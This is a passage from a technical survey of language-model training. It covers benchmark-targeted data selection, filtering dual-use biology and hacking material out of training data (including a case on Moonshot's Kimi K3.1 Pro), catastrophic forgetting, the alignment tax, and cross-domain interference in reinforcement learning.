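The ten benchmarks cover facts, common sense and language, so a model that improves on all of them might seem to have improved generally. The researchers checked this with 39 other benchmarks. They compared three models of about 7 billion parameters, each trained on 1.4 trillion tokens:

| How the text was chosen | The ten benchmarks | The 39 others |
|---|---|---|
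| To resemble the ten | 66.5 | 44.2 |
| To resemble the 39 | 65.0 | 46.4 |
| DCLM-Baseline filter | 64.8 | 46.3 |

The model targeted at the ten benchmarks scored highest on them but came third on the rest. The researchers found the same reversal when they repeated the comparison with a different pool of web text.

DCLM-Baseline is the fairest comparison, because the model targeted at the 39 benchmarks had an advantage on them. Its filter used every available example from those benchmarks, including ones also used for scoring. Compared with DCLM-Baseline, the model targeted at the ten benchmarks scored 1.7 points higher on those ten and 2.1 points lower on the 39.

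The researchers cite this as an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people make it their target. Ten benchmarks can stand in for general ability as long as developers choose text without regard to them, because whatever improves the ten then tends to improve other things too. This no longer holds when a filter is made from the ten, because it selects text that helps with those particular tests and discards pages that would have helped with one of the other 39 but don't resemble any example.

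Little of this improvement came from leaked test answers. Deleting passages that overlapped with the test questions lowered the score by only 0.2 points, and using the scored questions themselves as targets raised it by 0.1. The model did become better at the ten kinds of task, but the average score made the improvement look broader than it was.

Most developers don't use BETR, but they can get a milder version of the same effect. The developers of DCLM-Baseline, for example, tried several kinds of "good" text for their filter and kept those that led to the best benchmark scores, which were simple explanations from Reddit and example answers for AI assistants. If a company chooses its pretraining data by its effect on a dozen popular benchmarks, gains on those benchmarks are weak evidence about the model's other abilities. Testers can guard against this by including benchmarks that played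 no part in choosing the data.

Targeting many benchmarks also reduced the problem. The researchers added the 39 benchmarks as targets one at a time, in random order, and tracked accuracy on the ten, which were not targets. Accuracy hardly changed between one target and five, then rose reliably as more were added. With all 39 as targets, the model from the smaller training run averaged 60.9 on the ten, well above the 56.0 for unfiltered text and only 1.4 points below the model trained on data selected directly for the ten.

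### Larger models do better with milder filtering

Keeping 10% of the text was a default, and the best share depends on the size of the run. The researchers compared keeping 3%, 10%, 30% and all of the text, with the network and the amount of text growing together. The strictest filter won for runs below about 10²¹ arithmetic operations, 10% was best at around 10²², and 30% beyond 10²³. They summarised the trend as

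F = 4 × 10⁻⁵ · C^0.25,

where F is the best percentage of tokens to keep and C the number of operations in training. Ten times the computing therefore calls for keeping about 1.8 times as large a share.

A small network is trained on relatively little text, so it does best if nearly all of it is relevant. A larger one can learn from varied and messy text, so a strict filter that removes that variety hurts it more. The size of the network seems to matter more than the length of training. When the researchers held size fixed and added only tokens, the best share of text to keep rose much more slowly.

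The upper end of this trend, including the 30% figure, is extrapolated from the fitted curves, because the largest runs in the grid used about 6 × 10²¹ operations. Taken literally, the formula would recommend no filtering at about 4 × 10²⁵ operations, but the researchers warn that a different curve may fit better at that end. A strict filter would also force large developers to repeat the same text many times, because the top 10% of the second pool contains 630 billion tokens and production models typically train on more than 15 trillion.

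The researchers suggest that very large models trained on lightly filtered text with many different targets might avoid the trade-off between specialist and general ability. That would fit the strong all-round models at the top of public leaderboards, but the experiments were run at a much smaller scale. They also used only English text without code, and the researchers did not test whether the differences remain after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

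### Removing a dangerous subject

BETR discarded 90% of the text to favour some subjects. Some developers instead want to remove one dangerous subject and keep everything else. A model that has never learned how to make a pathogen more infectious is harder to misuse, particularly if its weights are public and anyone can undo later safety training. The trade-off depends on how much other knowledge the model loses along with that subject.

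*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compared a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on unfiltered text with models of the same size trained on text filtered to remove dual-use biology, meaning knowledge useful for both medicine and weapons. A language model extracted key terms from 24,453 relevant papers, and the filter flagged any document with at least two of these terms. The strict filter removed all flagged documents, 8.42% of the pretraining text. A milder one, used only in the last stage of training, passed flagged documents to a classifier that could clear harmless ones, and removed about half as many. Every model trained on 550 billion tokens in total, so the filtered models saw slightly more of the remaining text.

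On fill-in questions about dual-use biology, the filtered models did no better than chance. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss in unrelated abilities, which they tested with 53 of MMLU's 57 subjects, PIQA, Lambada and HellaSwag. Attackers who have the weights can try to teach a model the missing knowledge, but the filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of training on some 300 million tokens of relevant papers. When the prompt included a passage containing the answer, however, the filtered models could use the passage to answer.

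Four standard tests can't rule out every side effect, and side effects are most likely in related subjects. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tested for them there, using networks of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Medicine was a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, and biology was the related subject they wanted the networks to retain.

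Filtering medical text out of pretraining data also raises a network's error on biology, but less so when the filter works on tokens instead of whole documents. One text in Rathi and Radford's data is about hydroponic farming and mentions *E. coli* only in passing. A document filter has to keep or discard the whole article, whereas a token filter can filter out the few medical words and let the network learn from the rest. Rathi and Radford did this either by ignoring the network's errors on those words or by also replacing the words with a placeholder. They varied the strictness so that each filter removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens, and trained a network of 521 million parameters at each setting. At the same error on medical text, token filtering consistently left a lower error on biology.

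At the largest size, the filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams. One of the models described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Token filtering slightly lowered their scores in biology but did not noticeably lower them in other sciences or the humanities.

The effect on medicine also grew with network size. The largest network trained with token filtering predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered network trained with less than one 7,000th of the computation. With document filtering, the unfiltered network needed about one 30th. This is consistent with the finding that larger networks do better with milder filters, because a larger network learns more from every subject in its data and so loses more when a filter removes one.

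### Hacking and coding in Kimi K3.1 Pro

Medicine and virology consist mostly of facts, while hacking is closer to a skill and overlaps with ordinary programming. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, filtering seems to work better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. The Chinese company Moonshot AI tested how well filtering works for hacking when it released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026.

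Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of the earlier Kimi K3 with far more reinforcement learning, spread over hundreds of kinds of task. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), the model's hacking skill rose steadily as training after the first stage increased, although nobody had set out to teach it. Moonshot traced the skill to security tasks in the reinforcement learning and to security material in the mid-training data, which is selected text used to train a network after the main pretraining. For the public release, it removed both and kept the general coding tasks. The company planned to publish the weights but did not want a public model to be better at hacking than any existing system, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026).

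Moonshot then measured the loss on its own test of recently disclosed flaws in programs such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and has three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, lists the results:

| Model | Tasks solved |
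|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro trained with the security material | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3, its predecessor | 33.3% |

Removing the security data lowered the hacking score by 9.5 points, while the rest of the new training raised it by almost 48. About five-sixths of the improvement therefore didn't depend on security data added after pretraining. General practice at coding and long tasks probably explains most of that share, which would make this a case of transfer the developer didn't want. Moonshot also started from K3's finished pretraining, so the model kept whatever it had learned about security by then. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, filtered their text before training began.

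Even the 9.5-point drop is uncertain. The four percentages match a test of 21 tasks on which the models solved 19, 18, 17 and 7, though a multiple of 21 would also fit. With 21 tasks, the removal would have lowered the score by only two tasks. Even if no other results changed, chance alone would make both changes go the same way half the time. The drop could be significant at the usual 5% level only if the test had at least 63 tasks and the released model solved almost none of the tasks that the other version missed.

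Moonshot reports "consistent gains in every domain" for K3.1 Pro. Its score on an internal benchmark of long coding projects rose from 55.95% to 61.2%, and its share of false claims on a stress test fell from 23.4% to 8.3%. But these figures compare it with K3, and the extra reinforcement learning could have improved them even if removing the security tasks lowered scores by several points. The right comparison is with the version trained on the security material, but Maier's account includes that version's score only on the hacking test. If the removal did harm ordinary programming, debugging scores would probably show it, since debugging and exploiting a flaw both start with finding it. Claude Fable 5 also lost most on debugging after Anthropic added its cybersecurity filter.

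## Fine-tuning on one task without losing others

Pretraining covers a wide variety of text, but fine-tuning often concentrates on one kind of task, and a short run can undo abilities that took months to build. The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described this problem in 1989 as "catastrophic interference". They taught a small network to add 1 to other digits and then to add 2, and it lost the old sums as it learned the new ones. The later training did not penalize errors on the old sums.

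Modern training methods can also make a model lose earlier abilities. *CFA* (Kumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a small network to recognise items of clothing with 88.7% accuracy, then used reinforcement learning to teach it whether handwritten digits were odd or even. The network learned the second task almost perfectly, but its accuracy on clothing fell to 16.7%, not far above the 10% expected from guessing.

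### How a step on one task harms another

As the first section showed, a small training step of size η on task A changes the error on task B by about −η (g_A · g_B), where g_A and g_B are the gradients of the two errors. Suppose a network has only two parameters, with g_A = (3, 1), g_B = (−1, 2) and η = 0.1. The dot product is 3 × (−1) + 1 × 2 = −1, so B's error rises by about 0.1. A's error falls by about 0.1 × (3² + 1²) = 1.0.

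*Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020) calls such gradients conflicting and introduces a way to remove the harmful part of the step, by projecting A's gradient onto the directions that leave B alone:

g_A − (g_A · g_B / |g_B|²) g_B = (3, 1) + 0.2 × (−1, 2) = (2.8, 1.4).

The dot product of (2.8, 1.4) with g_B is zero, so to a first approximation the step no longer harms B. A's error still falls by 0.1 × (3 × 2.8 + 1 × 1.4) = 0.98. The projection slows A's progress only slightly because the two gradients are almost at right angles. If c is the cosine of the angle between them, the projection leaves a fraction 1 − c² of A's progress. Here c is −0.14, so 98% remains, but at −0.9 only 19% would.

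With more than two tasks, the method works through the pairs in random order. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) notes that the method's convergence proof covers only two tasks. *Recon* (2023) found that methods of this kind made conflicts only slightly less frequent over a training run, and sometimes more frequent. Large language models may not need such methods when they train on many tasks together. According to *PiKE* (2025), their gradients then mostly agree or are nearly at right angles, so conflicts are rare. But fine-tuning on A alone provides no such protection, and a developer who no longer has B's data can't calculate g_B.

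A conflict at one step also doesn't prove that the tasks conflict at the best solution. Call the network's two parameters x and y, and let the errors be L_A = (x − 2y)² and L_B = (2x − y)². At the point (1, 1), both errors are 1, and the gradients, (−2, 4) and (4, −2), conflict strongly. Yet both errors are zero at (0, 0), and training on their sum leads straight there. Every point with x = 2y solves A, but training on A alone leads to (1.2, 0.6), where B's error has risen to 3.24.

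### The alignment tax

OpenAI ran into this problem while building InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company fine-tuned GPT-3 on example answers and then applied reinforcement learning, with rewards from a second model that predicted which answers human raters would prefer. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of the same-sized GPT-3 85% of the time. But reinforcement learning on its own lowered scores on two reading-comprehension tests (SQuAD and DROP), on HellaSwag and on French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues called this an "alignment tax" and worried that it would encourage people to use models that do better on such tasks but are less aligned with what users want.

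Their remedy was to mix pretraining text back in. During reinforcement learning, the model maximised

average of [r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))] + γ × average of log π(t).

The first average covers customers' prompts x and the model's answers y. The reward is r. π(y|x) and π₀(y|x) are the probabilities of an answer under the current model and under the model before reinforcement learning. The β term penalises answers that have become much more likely. The second average covers passages t from GPT-3's pretraining text, so the γ term rewards the model for still predicting that text well.

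With γ = 27.8 and eight pretraining passages for every practice answer, the losses shrank on all of these tests, and raters liked the answers about as much as before. The model's HellaSwag score rose above GPT-3's, but its scores on DROP, SQuAD and translation still lagged. Ouyang and colleagues also tried raising β instead, up to 100 times the default on their smallest model, but this sharply lowered the reward without fully reversing the losses on DROP and SQuAD. This is probably because the β term restrains the model only on customers' prompts, and under 3% of those were questions about a supplied text.

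Part of the drop in scores may have come from a change of style. The tests cut each answer off at the first line break and scored DROP and SQuAD by overlap with a reference answer. A model that had learned to reply in full sentences would lose points even if it understood the passage as well as before.

*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar loss of abilities in OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, during reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension kept getting worse, while common-sense scores improved at first and then dropped.

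### Why reinforcement learning often forgets less

By 2025, several groups were reporting that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal made the most careful comparison in *RL's Razor* (2025). They taught a 3-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 three new tasks: solving mathematics problems, answering chemistry questions and using software tools. For reinforcement learning, the reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no penalty for changes to the model. For supervised fine-tuning on mathematics and chemistry, stronger models wrote the example answers. They tested the model's earlier skills on six benchmarks: HellaSwag, WinoGrande, MMLU, TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), IFEval (following instructions) and HumanEval (short programs).

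A higher learning rate can improve a model more on the new task but also damage its old skills more, so a single run of each method would prove little. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore trained dozens of models per method with different settings and compared the Pareto frontiers, meaning the best retention of old skills at each level of new skill. With reinforcement learning, the old scores hardly changed as accuracy on the new task rose. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar accuracy only by losing earlier skills. The loss was sharp even for a small gain in mathematics, while in chemistry and tool use it was worst at high accuracy. When a robot-control model learned to pick up a can, reinforcement learning also preserved its earlier skill of opening and closing drawers better than supervised fine-tuning did.

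Next they looked for a quantity that predicts forgetting. The best was the KL divergence between the starting model π₀ and the fine-tuned model π,

KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ π₀(y|x) log [π₀(y|x) / π(y|x)],

where the sum runs over possible answers y. They averaged it over prompts x from the new task, so measuring it needs no old data. It is zero if the two models give every answer the same probability, and large if fine-tuning has made formerly likely answers unlikely.

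The toy task in *CFA*, naming odd and even digits, comes from this paper and shows how two equally accurate models can differ in KL divergence. Any even digit counts as a correct answer for a picture of an even digit. Suppose the starting model answers "4" 60% of the time, "8" 20% and "3", which is wrong, 20%. After training, model S gives these answers 71.25%, 23.75% and 5% of the time, and model T gives them 5%, 90% and 5%. Both are right 95% of the time, but the KL divergence is 0.14 for S and 1.47 for T.

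In the toy setting, Shenfeld and colleagues made about 500 runs per method and fitted a curve of forgetting against KL divergence. One curve fitted both methods and accounted for 96% of the variance in forgetting (R² = 0.96). The distance the weights had moved accounted for only 34% to 58%, depending on the measure. For the language models, KL divergence accounted for 71%.

Reinforcement learning tends to produce models like S because it samples answers from the model itself and makes the good ones more likely, roughly in proportion to how likely they already were. Supervised fine-tuning pushes the model towards whatever the examples contain, such as "0" for every even digit. Shenfeld and colleagues also proved that, with rewards of 0 or 1, reinforcement learning converges to the perfect solution closest to the starting model. The proof relies on assumptions that neural networks don't generally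 satisfy. It also measures closeness by KL(π ‖ π₀), whereas the best predictor of forgetting was KL(π₀ ‖ π). In the toy setting, KL(π ‖ π₀) predicted forgetting almost as well, with an R² of 0.93.

If forgetting depends on distance from the starting model, supervised fine-tuning should also cause little forgetting when its examples are close to what the model would have said. To test this, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated, for each picture, the distribution of correct answers closest to the starting model's, and drew training labels from it. Supervised fine-tuning on these labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning on answers from a model already trained with reinforcement learning caused about as much forgetting as that model had shown. The choice of training answers therefore mattered more than the algorithm.

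### A rival explanation

Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, found a similar gap when they trained a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model on seven tasks in turn. After supervised fine-tuning on all seven, its scores averaged 10.4 points below their peaks, compared with 2.3 points after reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning lowered its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, from 47.5% to 30.6%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 48.3%.

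According to Shenfeld and colleagues, Lai's group at first attributed reinforcement learning's lower forgetting to negative examples, because it also makes wrong answers less likely. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this on the chemistry task by separately varying whether the answers came from the model itself and whether training used wrong answers. They found that negative examples were not the cause. Training only on the model's own correct answers led to about as little forgetting as full reinforcement learning, while training on other models' answers, right and wrong, led to about as much as supervised fine-tuning.

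In a revised version from June 2026, Lai and colleagues offer a different explanation. Their reinforcement learning method compares several answers to the same question and makes no update if all earn the same reward. Questions that the model always gets right, or always gets wrong, therefore don't change its parameters, whereas supervised fine-tuning pushes towards the example answer every time. This is compatible with Shenfeld's account, because when a model's own answers all earn the same reward, the pushes towards them cancel out on average. The selectivity therefore comes from using the model's own answers.

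Lai's experiment may exaggerate the gap. The supervised runs used ten times the learning rate of the reinforcement learning runs. On one task, questions about medical images, the model also learned much less from reinforcement learning, reaching 41.3% against 62.2% for supervised fine-tuning, and models that learn less of a new task usually forget less of what they could do before.

### Where the KL rule falls short

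Shenfeld and colleagues plotted earlier skills as a single score, which can hide a large drop in one skill. Kumar and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train vision-language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters on one new subject at a time, then tested them on ten general benchmarks. After training on medical images, a 2-billion-parameter model lost up to 67% of its score on a test of counting objects. Science and reasoning scores improved in the same runs, so the average hardly moved. Kumar and colleagues recommend reporting the worst declines alongside the average. They also found that text-only models forgot far less, which may partly explain the favourable result in RL's Razor.

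Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, suspected that models in earlier studies had already partly learned the tasks in pretraining. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on five recent tasks in sequence, including navigation, visual puzzles and financial charts. With a standard reinforcement learning method, average accuracy on these tasks was 70.1% right after training on each one and 55.9% after training on all five. The average on 11 general benchmarks fell from 59.5% to 50.9%, compared with 44.9% after supervised fine-tuning.

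Luo and colleagues argue that the KL divergence should be measured on old tasks. They prove that

loss on the old task ≤ B √(H × KL_old / 2),

where B is the range of the reward, H the maximum length of an answer in tokens, and KL_old the average KL divergence per token on the old task's prompts. With rewards between 0 and 1, answers of up to 100 tokens and a KL_old of 0.0002, the loss can't exceed 10 points. The KL divergence on new prompts gives no such guarantee unless the two tasks are similar. Shenfeld's rule is a correlation, and it should fail when training changes a model much more on some kinds of prompt than on others.

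Another small experiment suggests that a single measure of how far a model has moved from its starting point is not enough to predict how much performance it keeps. In *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026), two models had moved almost equally far by a different measure, but one kept 83% of its earlier performance and the other 95%.

Using a larger model does not reliably prevent these losses either. Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their supervised chemistry training on models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters and found the same trade-off at every size, although the larger models started from higher scores. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), by contrast, reports that larger models lost less helpfulness and safety as their KL divergence grew.

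### What the remedies cost

| Remedy | What it needs | Main cost | When to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower learning rate or earlier stop | Regular tests during training | Less of the new skill | Always, as a first try |
| Averaging old and new weights | Both sets of weights | Some of the new skill | When training is already finished |
| Replaying old data | Examples of the old tasks | Extra computing | When the abilities to protect are known |
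| Penalising changed outputs | Outputs of the starting model | Extra computing, slower learning | When nobody can list every ability at risk |
| Penalising changed weights | An estimate of which weights matter | Unreliable protection | When training on several tasks in turn without keeping old data |
| Low-rank updates | A restricted form of training | Sometimes much less of the new skill | For small adjustments on limited hardware |

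**Lower learning rates and early stopping.** In the earlier example with errors L_A and L_B, stopping halfway from (1, 1) to (1.2, 0.6) gives 75% of the possible gain on A with 43% of the harm to B, because A's error falls fastest at the start while B's rises faster as training continues. A lower learning rate has the same effect if the number of steps stays fixed, but not if the developer trains for longer to catch up. Shenfeld's supervised runs covered a ninefold range of learning rates, and tuning the rate did not close the gap with reinforcement learning.

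**Weight averaging.** A developer can also reach an intermediate point after training by using the weights (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ, where θ₀ are the old weights, θ the new ones and α a number between 0 and 1. Lin and colleagues compared this with early stopping, weight penalties, low-rank updates and a penalty on changed outputs. All of the methods reduced the alignment tax but lost some reward, and averaging had a better trade-off between the two than nearly all the others. Trying another α also needs no new training. *Online Merging Optimizers for Boosting Rewards and Mitigating Tax in Alignment* (2024) reports better results from merging weights during training. In tests by Kumar and colleagues, averaging caused less forgetting than plain reinforcement learning, but it gave up some of the new skill and left larger worst-case losses than their own method.

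Replay, which mixes old data into the new training data, directly protects the abilities the old data covers. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) explains that an update can harm an old task only as far as it changes the model's outputs on that task's prompts. But it is hard to replay enough data to cover all of a model's earlier abilities. Lin and colleagues replayed up to four times as much pretraining text as new data, but this was only about 0.01% of the pretraining corpus, and weight averaging still did better on two of three benchmarks. In a test by Lai and colleagues with a 3-billion-parameter model, adding 25% old data reduced the average forgetting in supervised fine-tuning from 4.4 points to 2.8, compared with 0.4 points for reinforcement learning without replay.

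The usual KL penalty on a model's outputs applies to prompts from the new task, so it has the weakness that Ouyang and colleagues ran into. Luo and colleagues found that this penalty made models learn new tasks less well and did not reliably help them remember old ones. They present this as a problem for RL's Razor, but that paper, by Shenfeld and colleagues, used no such penalty. In Kumar's main tests, the worst loss with a KL penalty was 36%, and on another model, Google's Gemma 4 E2B, it was 52.7%.

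Kumar and colleagues instead penalise changes in the model's predictions on 1,280 sequences of random tokens. These sequences pass through the same parameters as real text, so many unwanted changes show up in the outputs. Across three subjects and three model sizes, the worst loss on any of the ten benchmarks ranged from 0.1% to 9.1%. The method lengthened each training step by about 11%, compared with 37% for the KL penalty. With 320 sequences, carefully chosen real examples worked better than random tokens, but random tokens had caught up by 640. Most settings had only one run, and the largest model had 8 billion parameters. Kumar's theory also predicts that fully protecting abilities close to the new task requires real examples rather than random tokens.

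**Penalties on weights.** The best-known method, elastic weight consolidation, adds a penalty of (λ/2) Σ F_k (θ_k − θ₀,k)². F_k estimates how strongly the outputs on old tasks depend on parameter k, and λ sets the penalty's strength. The penalty approximates the KL divergence on old tasks, but only near the starting weights. Kumar and colleagues estimate that their runs left that region within about 120 of 600 steps. In one run with the penalty, a document-reading score fell from 64.4 to 3.8.

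Luo and colleagues avoid estimating F_k by protecting the parameters that moved most while the model was learning earlier tasks. This raised the final average score on their five tasks from 55.9% to 67.3%. Kumar and colleagues adapted the method to a single new task, where they had no earlier tasks to use for choosing which parameters to protect, and the score on one benchmark fell by 64.7%.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) restricts the change in each weight matrix to the product of two thin matrices. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and a rank of 16, training adjusts about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. This limits the kinds of change training can make but not their size, so it doesn't guarantee that old skills survive. In Kumar's tests on two small models from other families, LoRA's worst loss was 12.0% on Gemma 4 E2B, second only to random tokens, but at least 25.6% on InternVL3.5-1B.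 LoRA also didn't always teach the new subject as well as reinforcement learning did.

A developer can also change the training examples. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows mathematically, for a simple classifier, that examples can cause forgetting even if every answer is correct, because training also fits the style of the answers. If the model sometimes gets the new task right, the developer can collect the model's correct answers and fine-tune on those, as in Shenfeld's test of negative examples. If the model never gets it right, the examples have to come from elsewhere, and the developer will probably need one of the remedies above.

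## Reinforcement learning on mathematics, code, science and puzzles

Developers do much of their late training by reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and logic puzzles, where a program can check the answers. They usually want one model to be good at all of these. Several groups have trained open models on some subjects and measured the effect on others. Their results range from a collapse in coding performance to almost no interference.

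### How GRPO rewards an answer

Most of these experiments use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. For each question, the model writes a group of answers, typically 8 or 16. A program gives each answer a reward R, usually 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The answer's advantage is

A = (R − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

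If two of eight answers are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each right answer then has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. To keep a single batch from moving the model too far, it maximises

min(r · A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A),

where r is the answer's probability under the new parameters divided by its probability under the old ones. The clip function limits r to the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. With the common setting ε = 0.2, there is nothing to gain from making a right answer more than 20% likelier before the model writes new ones.

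If all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero, which produces the selective updates that Lai and colleagues described. The program also checks only text in a prescribed place, such as between a pair of tags, so the reward depends on an answer's format as well as its content.

### A number puzzle and a collapse in coding

Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, used GRPO on two versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters. The base model had gone through pretraining only, while the instruction-tuned version had also learned from example answers. The researchers trained copies of each on mathematics problems, on CountDown (a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers to reach a target), or on both. They then tested coding with HumanEval and with MBPP, a set of basic Python tasks:

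| Starting model | Training | HumanEval | MBPP | Coding average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | None | 70.12 | 64.80 | 67.46 |
| Base | Mathematics problems | 82.00 | 39.20 | 60.60 |
| Base | CountDown | 23.78 | 35.40 | 29.59 |
| Base | Both | 66.46 | 62.00 | 64.23 |
| Instruction-tuned | None | 82.93 | 62.80 | 72.87 |
| Instruction-tuned | Mathematics problems | 78.05 | 53.60 | 65.82 |
| Instruction-tuned | CountDown | 79.88 | 61.20 | 70.54 |
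| Instruction-tuned | Both | 80.49 | 54.40 | 67.44 |

CountDown practice lowered the base model's coding average by 38 points, but the instruction-tuned model's by only 2. Li and colleagues suggest that mathematics hinders coding because the two need different kinds of reasoning. That does not explain why ordinary mathematics problems raised the base model's HumanEval score by 12 points and lowered its MBPP score by 26, since both benchmarks ask for short Python functions. It also does not explain why adding those problems, which contain no code, to the CountDown practice prevented nearly all of the loss in the base model's coding scores.

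### Lost skill or changed format

Answer format explains these patterns better. During training, the prompt template required the model to reason inside one pair of tags and answer inside another. The HumanEval prompt repeats the instruction about answer tags. The MBPP prompt instead shows three solved tasks, with the code between a different pair of markers, and then a new task. Practice at answering mathematics problems in tags therefore prepares a model well for HumanEval but may conflict with the format of MBPP.

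Training on a mixture of mathematics and logic puzzles had the opposite effect. The base model's HumanEval score fell from 70.12 to 25.00, while its MBPP score stayed at 64.80. The layout of the prompts therefore doesn't predict which benchmark score will fall. Because the model wrote MBPP functions as well as before, the drop on HumanEval doesn't mean it had forgotten how to program.

Li and colleagues tested the effect of format directly on a base model that they had trained on knights-and-knaves puzzles, in which the solver works out from people's statements who is lying. They scored the same parameters on MBPP with three templates. The model got 3.0% with a bare prompt, 51.8% with the training template and 64.4% with the standard template for Qwen models. It had scored 64.8% before training. A tester who used only the training template would have reported a loss of 13 points, and nearly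 all of it disappears with the Qwen template. (The untrained model might also have scored higher with that template, but Li and colleagues give no figure for this.)

Training can also raise a benchmark score by teaching the answer format rather than the skill being tested. Training the base model on code raised its score on ZebraLogicBench, a set of logic-grid puzzles, from 0.27% to 31.24%. The benchmark requires answers in a structured data format, and the instruction-tuned model scored 31.50% with no extra training. The code training probably improved the base model's formatting much more than its logic.

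Most of the 38-point drop after CountDown practice was therefore probably not caused by a loss of coding ability. The exact share is unknown because Li and colleagues did not retest that model with other templates. Counting the answers where the scorer could not extract any code would give a first estimate.

The instruction-tuned model better indicates how large a real loss might be. After practice on mathematics problems, it solved 46 fewer of the 500 MBPP tasks, a drop of about 9 points. At most 418 results can have changed, so McNemar's χ² is at least 5.1, above the usual threshold for significance. The model also lost 5 points on HumanEval. A true loss of 5 to 9 points is plausible, though format may also account for part of that.

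### The order of subjects

Li and colleagues trained on all of a run's data at once. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, also tried training on one subject after another. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter base model, on 5,000 problems each in mathematics, science, logic and puzzles.

A model trained only on science scored 38.3% on GPQA, a graduate-level science test. Further training on mathematics cut this to 25.4%. A model trained on mathematics first and then science scored 40.8% on GPQA. It also scored higher in mathematics, at 83.3% compared with 77.8% for the model trained on science first.

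GPQA questions have four options, so a score of 25.4% is about what random guessing would give. The untrained model scored about 10%, well below chance, which suggests that the scorer could not read many of its answers. All the science practice used multiple-choice questions, so mathematics practice may have undone the model's habit of choosing a letter as well as any scientific reasoning. Yang and colleagues do not determine the cause.

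The percentages are consistent with a test of 198 questions, each answered five times. A 13-point loss on a test this size is much larger than chance variation. The 2.5-point gain from doing mathematics first amounts to about five questions and could be noise.

With three subjects there are six possible orders. The table compares some of them with a single mixed run and with three separate models, each trained and tested on one subject:

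| Training | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate models | 82.8 | 38.3 | 88.1 | 69.7 |
| All three mixed | 80.4 | 40.0 | 95.4 | 71.9 |
| Logic, mathematics, science | 84.0 | 36.7 | 87.3 | 70.0 |
| Mathematics, science, logic | 82.8 | 38.0 | 75.9 | 65.6 |
| Science, mathematics, logic | 78.2 | 27.0 | 63.8 | 56.3 |

The mixed model lost 2 points on mathematics and did better than the separate models on science and logic. The logic gain is uncertain because, during training, the logic-only model reached 97.7% on the logic test, compared with 95.4% for the mixed model. The 88.1% in the final comparison may therefore reflect different test settings.

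Forgetting cannot explain the whole effect of training order. When the model trained on science, then mathematics, then logic, it reached only 63.8% on logic. Logic came last, so no later training could have erased that skill. The earlier stages must have left the model less able to learn it.

*Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) offers a possible reason. In its experiments, training on chat first and mathematics second generally worked better than the reverse. The paper suggests that subjects which keep a model's answers varied should come early. This makes sense for GRPO, because a model that has settled on one approach will more often get every answer in a group wrong and learn nothing from the question.

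### Why other studies found little interference

In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (June 2025), Cheng, Hao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 base models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 problems from each of six subjects: mathematics, code, science, logic, predicting a program's inputs or outputs, and questions about tables. On most benchmarks, a model trained on the whole mixture matched or beat a model trained only on that benchmark's subject. At 32 billion parameters, the researchers saw no strong signs of interference between subjects.

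This is consistent with Yang's results, because Cheng and colleagues mixed the subjects instead of training on them one after another, and Yang's mixture also did well. Cheng's procedure could also have hidden some losses. They tested each model every ten steps and kept the version with the best average over 13 tests, so a collapse late in training would not show up.

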